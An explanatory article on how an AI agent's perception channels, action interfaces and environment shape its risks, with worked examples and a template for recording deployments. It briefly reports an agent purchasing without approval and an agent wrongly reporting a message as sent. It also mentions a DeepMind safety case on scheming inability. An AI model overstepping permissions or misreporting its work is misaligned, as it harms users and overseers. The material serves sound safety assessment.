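# How an AI agent's inputs, actions and operating environment shape its risks

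## Sensors, actions and environments: the ideas needed

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions that change them. Thermostats, warehouse robots and share-trading programs are all agents, as is an office assistant that runs on a large language model (a neural network that has learned from text to write, reason and call other software). Each works in a loop, taking in new information after it acts and then choosing its next action. The harm an agent can do depends on what it perceives, what it is able to do, and the surroundings it acts in.

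The loop connects the agent to the world through perception channels and action interfaces. A perception channel is any route by which information reaches the agent, such as a camera, a price feed, a screenshot, a document, or a software tool's output. An action interface is any route by which the agent changes something outside itself, such as a motor, a purchase order, an email, or an alert that sends a nurse to a bedside.

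### The textbook description

Most students meet the loop in the textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of the first edition (Russell and Norvig, 1995), draws the agent as a box that receives "percepts" through sensors and acts through "effectors". It also includes a performance measure, the criteria that decide how successful the agent is. Later editions say "actuators" instead of effectors and ask the designer to start by writing down the performance measure, environment, actuators and sensors. For a warehouse robot, the performance measure might be goods delivered on time with nobody hurt. The environment might be the aisles, the shelves and the people who work among them, the actuators might be wheels and brakes, and the sensors would be those the owner has bought.

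Two of the four entries, the performance measure and the environment, are easier to get wrong than they look. The designer chooses the performance measure, and a careless choice can reward the wrong behavior. *Russell Norvig Chapter 02*, a reader's notes on the textbook, gives the example of a vacuum cleaner that scores points for dirt collected, so it can dump the dirt and collect it again. The same notes describe the environment as, in practice, the part of the universe whose state the designer cares about. The designer therefore also chooses what the environment description includes, and may forget to include the night cleaners.

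### The formal model

The four-part description tells a designer what to list but gives no way to calculate. For that, researchers use the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, which came into AI from operations research. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, introduced it with a robot that must find its way around an office building where a corridor sometimes looks like a corner and its own wheels sometimes overshoot. The model has these parts:

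- **States.** A state *s* is one complete way the world could be, in every respect that matters to the outcome.
- **Actions.** An action *a* is one of the things the agent can do.
- **The transition rule.** T(s, a, s′) is the probability that the world ends up in state s′ if the agent takes action *a* in state *s*. In an example from *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025), the command "turn off lights" works 90% of the time, and in the other 10% a network delay or system error leaves the lights on.
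- **Observations.** An observation *o* is what the agent receives in place of the state. A second rule, O(s′, a, o), gives the probability of each observation once the action has produced its result.
- **Cost.** Each action in each state carries a number for how bad it is. Many authors write a reward instead, which is the same thing with the sign reversed. The agent should act so that the expected total is as good as possible, usually with later amounts counting for somewhat less.

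"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. "Partially observable" means that the agent receives the observation *o* but not the state *s*.

The model applies to software as well as robots. *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026) uses it to describe an agent that works in a company's digital workspace. The action might be an update to a customer record, and the observation is the response, which may be the updated record, a success message or an error. The state is the whole workspace, which is far too large to fit into a language model's input and is partly behind access controls.

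*RiOSWorld* (Yang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) sets 492 risky tasks for agents that see a computer through screenshots and operate it by mouse and keyboard. Alongside the reward for completing a task, the benchmark adds a separate score for triggering the risk, so it records unsafe behavior even when the agent completes the task.

### Hidden state

A hidden state is a fact about the environment that affects the outcome but that no perception channel reports. Spaan (2012), in *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, uses a world with two states to show how this differs from a noisy reading. If the sensor is right 80% of the time, each reading shifts the odds between the states but doesn't establish which one holds. The reading carries no information about the state if it is always the same in both.

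In the second case the agent has to respond to both states in the same way, because the only input to its policy, the rule by which it picks actions, is the history so far. That history consists of the first observation, the first action, the next observation, and so on up to the present. Suppose an aisle is empty on Monday and occupied on Tuesday, but every channel delivers identical readings on both days. The rule receives the same input both times, so it returns the same output. A rule with a random element gives the same odds on both days, so the robot may stop on Tuesday and drive on Monday, but it is just as likely to do the reverse. Russell and Norvig's textbook states that an agent's choice can draw on built-in knowledge and on everything it has perceived, "but not on anything it hasn't perceived".

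This argument does not depend on how capable the model is. A more capable model may notice a faint shadow that a weaker one ignores, but then the shadow was in the observations and the two histories were never identical. It may also decide to go and look. This works because it makes the histories differ, but the agent needs a channel through which to look. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that, in the formal model, an action taken to gain information is an action like any other, with its own penalty. In Spaan's example, the operator must stop a machine to inspect it.

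Memory can help an agent that cannot fully observe its state. Spaan describes an example from earlier research in which an agent moves between two states that look alike. The agent has two actions, and each is right in only one of the states. The right action earns a point and switches the state, while the wrong one loses a point and leaves the state unchanged. If each step counts for 90% as much as the one before, an agent that could see the state would collect 10 points in total. An agent without memory gets −8 at best if it always picks the same action, and 0 on average if it chooses by tossing a coin. An agent that remembers its last action and alternates between the two gets at least 8.

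Kaelbling and colleagues represent an agent's memory as a belief state, a probability for every possible state, which the agent revises after each action and observation. Their small example has four squares in a row. The third is the goal, and the other three look the same. The robot starts equally likely to be in any of those three. It tries to move east twice, with a one in ten chance of going the wrong way each time, and sees no goal after either attempt. It can now assign a 74% probability to being in the far eastern square, even though that square looks the same as the other two. They add that a correctly computed belief state already contains everything the past can reveal about the present, so no method, however clever, can extract more from the same readings.

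### A warehouse robot

That ceiling is easy to calculate in a made-up case. A robot arrives at the mouth of an aisle and must drive in or stop. Someone is in the aisle 5% of the time, and no sensor reports it. Driving into an occupied aisle carries a penalty of 1,000, stopping carries a penalty of 10 for lost time, and driving into an empty aisle carries none. Whether an aisle is occupied doesn't depend on whether the last one was, so memory doesn't help.

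If the robot always drives, the expected cost is 0.05 × 1,000 = 50 per aisle. If it always stops, the cost is 10. If it drives at random some fraction *q* of the time, the expected cost is 10 + 40*q*, which is lowest when *q* is zero. The best policy is therefore to stop at every aisle, and a better model in the same robot would do the same. A robot that could see perfectly would stop only for people, at an expected cost of 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 per aisle. The hidden state therefore adds 9.5 to the expected cost per aisle.

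Now the owner fits a detector that raises an alarm for 90% of occupied aisles and 5% of empty ones. The robot stops when the alarm sounds and otherwise drives.

| Aisle | Detector | Share of aisles | Robot | Adds to expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupied | Alarm | 4.5% | Stops | 0.45 |
| Occupied | Silent | 0.5% | Drives in | 5.00 |
| Empty | Alarm | 4.75% | Stops | 0.475 |
| Empty | Silent | 90.25% | Drives in | 0 |

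The total is about 5.9 per aisle, so the detector is worth about 4.1 per aisle to the owner. Driving has a lower expected loss than stopping only when the chance of a person in the aisle is below 1%, since 1% of 1,000 is the 10 lost by stopping. Without the detector, the robot puts that chance at 5%. The detector helps because its silence lowers the estimate to about 0.55%, which is below the threshold. An alarm raises it to about 49%.

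Most of the remaining cost, 5.0 of the 5.9, comes from the people the detector misses. The robot that always stopped was useless, but it never hit anyone. Adding the detector lowers the average cost, but the robot now drives into an occupied aisle one time in 200. Whether that is tolerable depends on what the figure of 1,000 stands for, which is hidden in a single expected cost. This is a good reason to count harm separately, as Yang and colleagues do.

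### Hazard, risk, operating domain and assurance claim

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, complained that AI researchers had borrowed terms from safety engineering and blurred their meanings. In safety engineering, a hazard is a condition that can lead to harm, such as a moving robot in an aisle with a person in it. The risk of a hazard combines how likely the harm is with how severe it would be, so the same hazard is a larger risk when the robot is a forklift than when it is the size of a shoebox.

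An operating domain is the stated set of conditions under which the agent is meant to work. Vehicle engineers, who developed the idea, call it the operational design domain. For the warehouse robot, it might be "indoor aisles, occupied no more than 5% of the time, detector working". An assurance claim is a testable statement that a deployment is acceptably safe under stated conditions, together with the evidence for it. An example would be "Within its operating domain, this robot enters an occupied aisle no more than five times in a thousand", if someone had decided that this rate was acceptable and had test records showing that the robot met it.

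Khlaaf also insists that harm can come from a system that meets its specification. The warehouse robot, for example, hits people even though its detector performs as advertised, its policy is the best available, and no part breaks.

### Why a model is not safe by itself

The same robot, with the same detector and software, poses more risk in a busier warehouse where people occupy 10% of the aisles. When the detector finds no one, the chance that someone is in the aisle is now about 1.2%, which is above the threshold, so the robot should stop even then. If it keeps its old policy, its average loss is about 11.4 per aisle, more than if it never entered an aisle. It also drives into an occupied one in 1 of every 100 aisles, instead of 1 in 200.

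The severity of a failure also depends on where it happens. The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) gives the example of a robot spilling water, which does less harm in a laboratory than in the home of someone who needs assistance. Safety engineers reached the same general conclusion long ago. Understanding Society's *System safety engineering* (2014) quotes Nancy Leveson, an influential researcher on software accidents: "Safety is a system property, not a component property". A well-known example is the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose software killed patients, although the same software components had done no harm in an earlier machine, the Therac-20.

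For agents that run on language models, the component is the model. Engineers call the software around it the harness, which feeds the model its inputs, keeps its memory and carries out the actions it requests. *Boiling the Frog* (2026), a benchmark of agent safety, treats safety as a property of a model that works through a particular harness in a particular environment. Researchers differ on what they count as part of the agent. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) counts tools as part of the environment, which is sensible in an experiment that compares agents by giving them all the same tools. Somebody who has to approve an installed system needs to consider both the agent and its environment. Here, "deployment" means one installed agent together with its model, software, tools, credentials and environment.

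Measurements from 2026 support this view, though they also show that the choice of model matters. *HarnessRisk* (2026) ran 14 combinations of model and harness through 128 sandboxed workflows and found that the safety ranking of models can change substantially from one harness to another. A safety score from one harness is therefore weak evidence about safety in another. *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026) found that the choice of model mattered far less than a configuration decision the firm had probably not made consciously, though this is a single study, and it covered only small firms. *OpenSkillRisk* (2026), which tested agents on risky third-party add-ons, found that stronger models were generally safer when the harness stayed the same, but that recognising a danger did not guarantee avoiding it. Gemini 3.1 Pro, in Google's command-line harness, scored 73% on awareness of the risk, and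 the attacks still succeeded 27% of the time.

Researchers disagree about how far to push the conclusion. In *AI safety is not a model property* (AI as Normal Technology, 2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that making a model nobody can misuse is like making a computer nobody can use for bad things. Hidden state is much of what makes their argument persuasive, since a request to draft an email telling staff to reset their passwords can read the same whether it comes from the IT department or a thief. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, objected that the claim is too sweeping because some protective measures belong in the model and others in the system or the setting around it. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) describes a similar division of labour, in which work on frontier models looks at dangers not tied to one application,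 such as instructions for making bombs or an ability to evade human control, while traditional safety engineering assesses a system in its context of use.

Work on a model can reduce a hazard wherever the model is used, but that doesn't mean anyone can certify the model alone, because the likelihood and severity of harm both depend on facts outside it. An assurance claim that omits those facts is hard to check. In one safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough, Google DeepMind argued that a model lacked the ability to scheme against its developers. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that the reviewers could not tell from DeepMind's paper whether "AI model" meant the language model alone or also its tools, long-term memory and guardrails. DeepMind's paper gave the setting as "internal deployment" but did not fully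 specify which teams would use the model, for what purposes, or under whose oversight.

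## Recording what a deployed agent can see, do and reach

The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case could not tell what the word "model" covered. An assessor can avoid that problem by first writing a record of the deployment. The record identifies the model and the software around it, and lists every perception channel, every action interface and the credentials they use (the passwords, keys and access tokens that other systems check before giving the agent access). It also describes the environment and names an owner who is responsible for the agent and can switch it off.

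Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, propose much the same list for banks, plus a record of when the configuration was in force. They also want to know which agents may pass tasks or credentials to which others when several work together. A vendor's documentation can show what a product can do, but what the installed agent can reach depends on the buyer's settings. Hsu and colleagues add that even the teams that deploy agents don't always measure their own agents' reach.

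### Perceiving, reasoning and acting

The record needs consistent terms for its entries. The plainest set comes from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *Lessons Learned from the Consortium*, published in August 2025 after a workshop with about 140 experts, sorts tools by what they let a model do. Perception tools query a database, search the internet or read a screen. Reasoning tools include calculators, simulations and memory. Action tools log in to accounts, run code, change a calendar, make phone calls or direct another agent.

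A second scheme in the same document combines what a tool may change with how far the deployer can trust the operating environment. "Write" here means any change to a system's state.

| Surroundings | Read only | Constrained write | Write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | Answering from a store of documents | Working through one application | Writing code in a trusted repository |
| Untrusted | Researching on the open internet | Using a browser | Operating a whole computer |

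The label "read only" can be misleading, because a tool that changes nothing may still give information away. If an assistant searches the web for a client's name and the word "insolvency", the search company receives both. The record needs to list such a tool as both a perception channel and an action interface.

### What the tool counts show

The distinction between perceiving and acting also lets researchers measure how agents are changing. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) applied it to 177,436 tools that developers published between November 2024 and February 2026. The tools came from 19,388 public servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the main open standard for connecting language models to outside software. An MCP server is a small program that offers an agent one or more tools, such as one that reads a file and another that edits it.

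Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, labelled each tool as perception, reasoning or action based on its name, description and input format. Human validators with graduate degrees in machine learning labelled samples of 100 and agreed with the model 81% of the time. Claude also judged whether each server gave access to a constrained environment, such as one company's booking system, or an unconstrained one, such as the web, and agreement on this was 72%. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly, was 0.7 for the tool labels and only 0.3 for the environment labels, so the figures on unconstrained environments are less reliable than those on tool types.

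Action tools rose from 27% to 65% of usage, measured by downloads, over the 16 months, and tools for unconstrained environments rose from 41% to 50%. Tools that control a browser or a whole computer accounted for much of the shift. Over the whole period, 36% of published tools could act and 14% gave access to an unconstrained environment, but these tools made up 65% and 45% of downloads. The two properties tend to occur together, since 94% of downloads of general-purpose servers involved an ability to act. Stein infers that potentially consequential actions are taking place in the least controlled environments.

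Downloads are a weak proxy for use, because an agent may never call a server that somebody has installed. Stein could match only 3,854 of the servers to download figures and had to count each download as one use of every tool on the server. If a server has nine tools that read and one that writes, each download adds nine perception uses and one action use, even if the agent mostly writes. The figures also omit private copies and servers that run remotely. On one of the two registries that supplied the data, 13 servers made up 79% of downloads, so a few wrong labels could shift the totals noticeably.

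Stein accepts that the data may mostly show which tools developers are trying out. Tools for office and administrative work made up only about 1% of downloads. The study is good evidence that developers increasingly install tools that can change things, but it gives little information about what the assistant in a particular office can do.

### Access, permission and criticality

A list of tools also leaves out how much depends on the systems they touch. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second International AI Safety Report, describe an agent's surroundings by three features:

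- **Criticality** is the importance of the systems or processes the agent interacts with, such as a power grid or a cloud computing platform.
- **Access** covers the resources and channels through which it can affect the world, such as an internet connection.
- **Permissions** are its authorisations to take specific actions, such as running code or making a payment.

They use these features to judge the risk of losing control of an AI system altogether, but the features apply equally to everyday accidents. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the research organisation Apollo Research, had already proposed a similar set of three for the same purpose. Their example of criticality is an AI system in the military. A system that only transcribes archival documents poses a different risk from one that takes part in targeting, even though the military uses both.

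Stix and colleagues also explain why access and permission need separate entries. To post on a social media site, an agent needs both a connection to the site and permission to post, and it may have one without the other. With only the connection, for example, it may be able to read the site but not post. They advise deployers to consider every action that each kind of access would enable, then use permissions to rule out as many as the task allows.

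The word "permission" can refer to a rule or to a technical limit. A manager might tell an assistant not to buy anything, which is a rule, or the payment system might reject the assistant's credential, which is a technical limit. Stix and colleagues cite a case in which a user told OpenAI's Operator agent only to find the cheapest option, and it made a purchase without asking, although OpenAI had trained it to ask before irreversible actions such as purchases. A useful record therefore has one column for what the owner allows and another for what the connected systems will accept.

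*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) proposes organising the analysis around capabilities, such as making transactions or running code, rather than individual tools. Several competing search tools give an agent much the same ability, while one connection to the code-hosting site GitHub lets it both read proposed changes and commit new code. A list of capabilities is also easier for a layperson to follow and doesn't go out of date when the firm changes supplier. It is less helpful to an engineer who has to cut off access, because that means revoking the credential for a particular tool. The record of a single deployment should therefore list each capability next to the tools that provide it.

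### The four-part scope

Once an assessor has listed what the agent can do, the owner still has to state what it is supposed to do, in terms that a test could prove wrong. Hsu and colleagues designed the Agent Reliability Profile for this. For a deployment *D*, they write its scope as

S(D) = (T, O, A⁺, A⁻, C)

The symbols stand for four parts, since the two lists of actions count as one:

- **T, the autonomy tier,** is how much the agent does without a person, and who or what takes over when it cannot continue.
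- **O, the operating domain,** covers the use case, the data, the customers, the jurisdiction and the cost of failure.
- **A⁺ and A⁻** are the classes of action that the owner permits and prohibits.
- **C, the control envelope,** is the set of safeguards around the agent, such as approval steps, spending caps, network restrictions and logs.

The claim about the tier is false if a person is supposed to approve each step but the logs show that people approve everything by reflex. The claim about the domain is false if the agent keeps operating after leaving it. The claim about actions is false if the agent's credentials allow a class of action outside A⁺, even if the agent has never taken such an action. The claim about controls is false if a safeguard is documented but missing from the running software.

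Each entry must also show whether it was measured, read from the live configuration, found in a document or taken on the owner's word, or whether there is no evidence for it. Keeping a separate list of prohibited actions exposes gaps, because an action that appears on neither list is one nobody has made a decision about.

The proposal is a working draft from September 2026, and we don't yet know whether two banks would describe the same agent the same way. Its form is still useful outside banking.

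### A record for an office assistant

Suppose the office manager of a 40-person accountancy firm has an assistant that reads her mail and calendar, browses the web and sends messages on the firm's chat service. The record begins with the facts that identify the deployment:

- **Model:** the exact version, and the company that hosts it.
- **Software:** the harness and its version, with memory switched on and a setting that makes the manager approve each chat message.
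- **Environment:** the firm's live accounts, which receive mail from clients and strangers.
- **Owner:** the office manager.
- **In force from:** 9 a.m. on 1 October 2026.

The next part covers the tools. The last column comes from each account's settings, because the column before it already records the owner's intentions.

| Tool | What reaches the agent | Changes the owner allows | Changes the credentials allow |
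|---|---|---|---|
| Mail | Messages and attachments from anyone | None | Send and delete mail, set up forwarding |
| Calendar | The manager's events and incoming invitations | None | Create, move and cancel events |
| Browser | Public pages, and any site where the manager has a saved login | None | Anything the manager could do on those sites |
| Chat | Messages from colleagues and outside guests | Send messages to colleagues | Send messages to colleagues and guests |

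The four-part scope then fits in a paragraph. The assistant carries out multi-step tasks, and the manager approves each message before it goes out. Its operating domain is scheduling and routine questions for one manager, and excludes advice to clients. The assistant may read mail, the calendar and public web pages, and it may message colleagues. It may not send mail, change the calendar, buy anything or pass client documents to anyone outside the firm. The controls are the approval step and a log of every tool call.

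The assessor should rate the scheduling assistant's criticality by what it can reach rather than by its purpose. A mistake in the manager's diary would not endanger anyone's life, but the assistant can also reach the accountancy firm's mailbox, which contains tax returns and bank details. A stranger who could send mail from it could ask clients to pay into a different account.

### A read-only policy and a credential that can write

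The last two columns of the table differ in every row. In the mail row, which is typical, the owner wants the assistant only to read, but whoever connected the account accepted the standard set of rights, which includes sending and deleting. Hsu and colleagues give almost the same example, in which a policy specifies read-only access but the credential allows writing. They require a profile based on documents and settings to show the conflict, and a profile at the next level of assurance to include a test of where the access boundary actually lies.

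For the assistant, the test takes a few minutes. Someone uses its credential to send a message to a test address. If the message arrives, the firm should replace the credential with a read-only one and repeat the test. Telling the assistant in its prompt never to send mail would not change the last column of the table.

### Tools that can do almost anything

Even with the new credential, the assistant can send mail, because the browser can still open the firm's webmail using the manager's saved login. It doesn't need her approval, since the approval step applies only to chat messages. Someone who checked only the mail tool would have correctly recorded it as read-only and missed this route.

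The advice to consider every action becomes impractical for general-purpose tools. An assessor can list everything a calendar tool does, because it has a handful of commands. For a browser, the list would have to include whatever anyone can do on any website. A tool that runs code is just as open-ended, since a program can do whatever its account on the computer allows. Stein makes the same comparison between a tool that transfers cryptocurrency, whose risks are clear, and a browser tool, which can download either a file the user needs or malware. Stein also concedes that counting general-purpose tools cannot show what agents do with them.

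A better approach is to limit what the tool can reach and record the limits. The firm could give the browser its own profile, with no saved logins or payment cards, and block every site outside an approved list at the network level. Whoever writes the record can then rule out whole groups of actions without listing each one. These limits make the assistant less useful, because it cannot look up a new supplier until somebody approves the supplier's site. Stix and colleagues accept that such restrictions reduce a system's usefulness, and they expect economic pressure to weaken the restrictions over time.

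The capability list that Khoo and colleagues recommend also helps here, because the assessor has to look for every route to each result on it. An entry for "send mail as the manager" will lead the assessor to the browser. An entry for "pass client information outside the firm" leads to more routes, including a chat message to a guest, a web form and the text of a search. Some of these routes need two tools, one to read the information and another to send it. Hsu and colleagues describe the same problem in groups of agents, where one retrieves data, another prepares a transaction and a third submits it, although no single agent could have done all three.

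### A tool that arrives later

In November, the manager adds a tool that saves attachments to the firm's shared folders. Outside guests can open some of those folders, so the assistant can now disclose a client's tax return by filing it in the wrong place. The original four tools form six pairs, and the fifth adds four more. A review of the new tool by itself would miss the four new pairs.

Sometimes an agent's tools or model change without anyone at the firm deciding to change them. The developer of an MCP server may add a tool in the next release, or the company that hosts the model may update it. Hsu and colleagues warn that a deployment can lose its bounds in this way "without any explicit institutional decision". By Stein's count, the number of public tools rose from about 4,900 in January 2025 to 177,000 in February 2026. The harness can catch some of these unplanned changes if it compares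 the available tools with the record each time it starts and refuses to load any that aren't listed.

This problem is harder for large firms, because many of them build agents on a shared internal platform. Hsu and colleagues cite the payments company Stripe, whose platform connects a single agent service to more than a thousand skills and tools and lets teams create and modify their own agents continuously. Nobody could keep a record of each agent by hand. Hsu and colleagues propose that the platform have its own profile, which sets an upper limit on what any agent built on it can do, and that its software keep an unalterable record of what each session could reach. A single session that exceeds the limit disproves the claimed limit for every agent on the platform. That standard is demanding, but one credential template with excessive rights would affect all the agents at once, and none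 of their individual records would reveal it.

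## Choosing what the agent perceives

An entry such as "camera" or "calendar feed" in the record identifies a channel but doesn't show whether it is good enough for the job. To judge that, a designer needs to know whether any channel measures the fact that decides the outcome, how accurate the channel is in each condition the agent will meet, how old a reading can be when the agent acts on it, and whether the channels tend to fail together. Each of these problems has different visible signs in the agent's behavior, and it helps to know them before the first accident.

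### Whether a channel measures the right thing

Many input channels give an agent only a proxy for the fact it needs. *Tactile* (2026), a proposal for how agents should operate desktop software, gives the example of a screenshot that shows the word "Send". The screenshot usually doesn't show whether the word belongs to a working button, or which part of the window will receive the next keystroke. An agent may click on the word, see no error and wrongly report that it has sent the message.

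This failure is hard to detect from outside because the agent acts exactly as it would if the message had been sent, and its log contains only normal readings. The first sign is usually a bad outcome, such as a call from a client who is still waiting for a reply.

A designer can look for such gaps by listing each decision the agent makes, the fact that should change it, and the channel that provides that fact. The office assistant has no channel that shows whether a client has received a message. A copy in the sent folder is better evidence than a click, but the assistant may still have mistyped the address.

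### Accuracy in each condition

The detector in the warehouse example raises an alarm for 90% of occupied aisles. Suppose this figure is an average across clear and dusty air. The air is clear 90% of the time, and the detector then raises an alarm for 94% of occupied aisles. The rest of the time the air is dusty, and the rate falls to 54%. Everything else stays the same, including the 1% threshold for stopping.

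When the detector is silent in clear air, there is a 0.3% chance that someone is in the aisle, so the robot should drive. In dust, the chance is about 2.5%, so it should stop. A robot that follows the same rule in both conditions still drives into an occupied aisle one time in 200 overall, but nearly half of those entries happen in the tenth of its working time when the air is dusty. If the robot could tell when the air was dusty and stopped at every aisle until the air cleared, the expected loss per aisle would fall from 5.9 to about 4.6, and it would enter an occupied aisle about one time in 370.

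A channel like this works well for weeks and then fails several times in a day. The errors cluster by weather, time of day or site, and the overall error rate may still look acceptable. An assessor should therefore ask for accuracy in each condition, and how the agent detects which condition it is in.

That second requirement is easy to overlook. Electrek, a news site about electric vehicles, describes a crash involving Smart Summon, a feature that drives a Tesla across a car park with nobody at the wheel. The system failed to detect that something was blocking its cameras, and the car hit parked vehicles. *Tesla Smart Summon investigation closed by NHTSA* (2026) reports that Tesla later updated the software so that it would miss fewer blockages from snow and condensation. (NHTSA is the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road-safety regulator.)

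### How old a reading can be

Suppose a car's camera takes a picture every 0.2 seconds, and the software needs 0.1 seconds to turn each picture into a list of objects. The agent receives the first list 0.1 seconds after the first picture. The second picture comes at 0.2 seconds and its list at 0.3 seconds, so just before then the agent is still acting on a picture that is almost 0.3 seconds old. In general:

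worst-case age = sampling interval + processing delay

At 30 metres per second (108 km/h), the car travels 9 metres in 0.3 seconds, roughly two car lengths. The average age of a reading is 0.2 seconds, or 6 metres of travel, so a specification that gives only the average understates how old a reading can be. If the software drops one picture, the worst case rises to 0.5 seconds and 15 metres.

The same calculation applies to visibility checks, because fog can appear just after a check. In an invented example, a system checks once a second, takes half a second to reach a result and alerts the driver immediately. If the driver needs two seconds to respond, up to 3.5 seconds pass between the fog appearing and the driver's response, and the car travels up to 105 metres. In its letter *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asks Tesla for the real figures: how long the system takes to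 recognise poor visibility once it comes into view, to decide whether to stay engaged, to alert the driver and, after the alert, to disengage.

An agent with stale readings chooses actions that suit an earlier moment. For example, a car brakes based on where a pedestrian was, or an office agent clicks where a button was before the page moved. The errors grow with speed, so they may disappear when an engineer repeats the test slowly. A frozen feed is harder to spot because it keeps delivering the same plausible value, and the agent's behavior can look unusually steady. Timestamping each reading when it is measured lets the software reject those that are too old.

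The sampling interval also determines which events the agent can miss completely. If an agent takes a screenshot every five seconds and a warning appears for only two seconds, the warning may never reach the model, however quickly the software processes each image.

### Channels that fail together

The usual protection against failures in one channel is to add a second. If each channel fails once in 1,000 uses and the failures are independent, both fail together once in a million uses, on average.

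Now suppose that a tenth of each channel's failures come from a cause that disables both, such as a loss of power. That cause occurs once in 10,000 uses. The remaining failures are still independent and coincide slightly less than once in a million uses. The chance of losing both channels is therefore about one in 10,000, around 100 times higher than first calculated.

Almost all the remaining risk comes from the shared cause. Eliminating every other fault in both channels would barely change the total, and adding a third channel with the same weakness wouldn't help much. Cutting the shared cause's fraction of failures from a tenth to a hundredth would reduce the chance of losing both channels to about one in 91,000. Reliability engineers call this fraction the beta factor. It is usually harder to measure than the failure rate of a single part because joint failures are rare.

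These failures can be especially misleading to an outside observer, because two channels that are wrong in the same way give matching readings. A monitor that checks for mismatches will not raise an alert, and an operator may take the match as confirmation. Testers can find the weakness by identifying what the channels share, such as a lens cover, a clock, a supplier or a piece of software, and disabling each in a test.

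Some systems that seem redundant share their most important component. *Tesla Smart Summon investigation closed by NHTSA* also reports that Tesla added object detections from a separate neural network in November 2025. A second network may catch objects that the first misclassifies, but if both receive images from the same cameras, snow on a lens can make both fail.

### Screenshots, accessibility trees and program interfaces

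The designer of an agent that uses a computer can usually choose how the agent perceives an application. A screenshot gives the model an image of the screen. An accessibility tree is a structured description of the screen that includes the name, type and state of each button or text box. Developers created it for screen readers, which read the screen aloud to blind people. A direct program interface bypasses the screen. For example, a calendar service might return an event's start time as a labelled field.

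Screenshots are available almost everywhere, while the details in accessibility trees vary between platforms and applications and are sometimes missing. *OS-Omni* (2026), a benchmark that covers several operating systems, uses screenshots in its main experiments for this reason. *Tactile* adds that accessibility trees can be out of date or misleading.

*Trained on What Screen Readers Cannot Read* (2026) examined collections of interface data used to train computer-using agents. In the newer collection, about 43% of the elements that needed a description had none. For input controls, such as text boxes, the figure was 73%, or 69% if hint text counted as a name. The true share may be somewhat lower, because the data did not show which images were decorative and so needed no description. Even so, an agent that receives only the accessibility tree may be unable to tell an unnamed box for the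 amount from one for the account number.

No single input was best across the available measurements. *ProjGuard* (2026), a paper on safety monitoring for these agents, compared screenshots alone, screenshots with the tree, and "set-of-marks", which labels the elements in the image. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) compared the tree with and without screenshots on a calendar site. The table shows how often each agent completed its ordinary tasks.

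| Model | Comparison | Screenshot | Tree | Both | Set-of-marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | *ProjGuard* | 59.0% | – | 59.0% | 56.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | *ProjGuard* | 61.5% | – | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | *It's a TRAP!* | – | 12.5% | 8.6% | – |

The rows come from different tasks, so it makes sense to compare scores only within a row. Adding the tree made no difference to GPT-5.2's score and raised Claude's by 6.5 percentage points. Gemini scored lower with screenshots added, with 9 successes in 105 attempts against 13 in 104 without them, but that difference could easily be chance. A test of that size would often miss a gap as large as Claude's. Newer models have replaced all three, so a firm choosing an input should repeat the comparison on its own model and applications.

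More input also takes time. *OSWorld-Human* (2025) found that building the tree added much more delay in applications with many elements, such as the LibreOffice office suite. The tree could also add thousands of tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) to every step. With the tree, agents needed fewer steps in some applications but more in Visual Studio Code and Chrome. When the tree takes longer to build, the agent's view of the screen is also older, by the arithmetic above.

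None of these comparisons includes a direct program interface, so they can't show how much one would improve task success. Such an interface should eliminate one class of error, since the agent no longer has to read a date from pixels or guess which box is which. But the interface returns only the fields its developer chose to include. If a supplier's website displays a banner saying that its bank details have changed, the payment interface may omit that notice. A wrong value can also look valid, for example if the service gives a time in another time zone.

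Measuring only task success also misses many errors. *BeSafe-Bench* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 agents on 1,312 tasks on websites, on phones and with simulated robots. No user or outsider was trying to cause harm. The best agent completed fewer than 40% of tasks without breaching a safety condition, and in the worst case, 41% of tasks were completed but involved unsafe behavior. The researchers deliberately built risks into the tasks, so these are not rates to expect in an ordinary office.

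Results from real use have a different bias because people choose which tasks to attempt. *Are We There Yet?* (2026) studied blind people who used agents to operate desktop programs, and found that success depended partly on how the application was structured and how visible its controls were. Some participants avoided tasks involving banking or passwords, and some gave up on a type of task after repeated failures. The success rates may therefore be higher than they would be for everything participants wanted done.

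A combination of inputs is sensible for most deployments. The office assistant could get event times from the calendar's program interface, use the tree to find controls in other software, and fall back on a screenshot when the tree has gaps. *Tactile* similarly proposes using the tree first, then text recognition, then a screenshot. A screenshot and a tree are useful checks on each other when a label is missing, but both come from the same application, so if it displays yesterday's bank balance, both will show the wrong number.

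### Camera-only driving in poor visibility

The US investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving system (FSD) concerns accuracy across conditions, delay and shared causes. FSD (Supervised) steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. Tesla used cameras and radar until mid-2021, when it began moving to cameras alone. It also introduced software to detect when poor visibility had degraded the cameras' performance.

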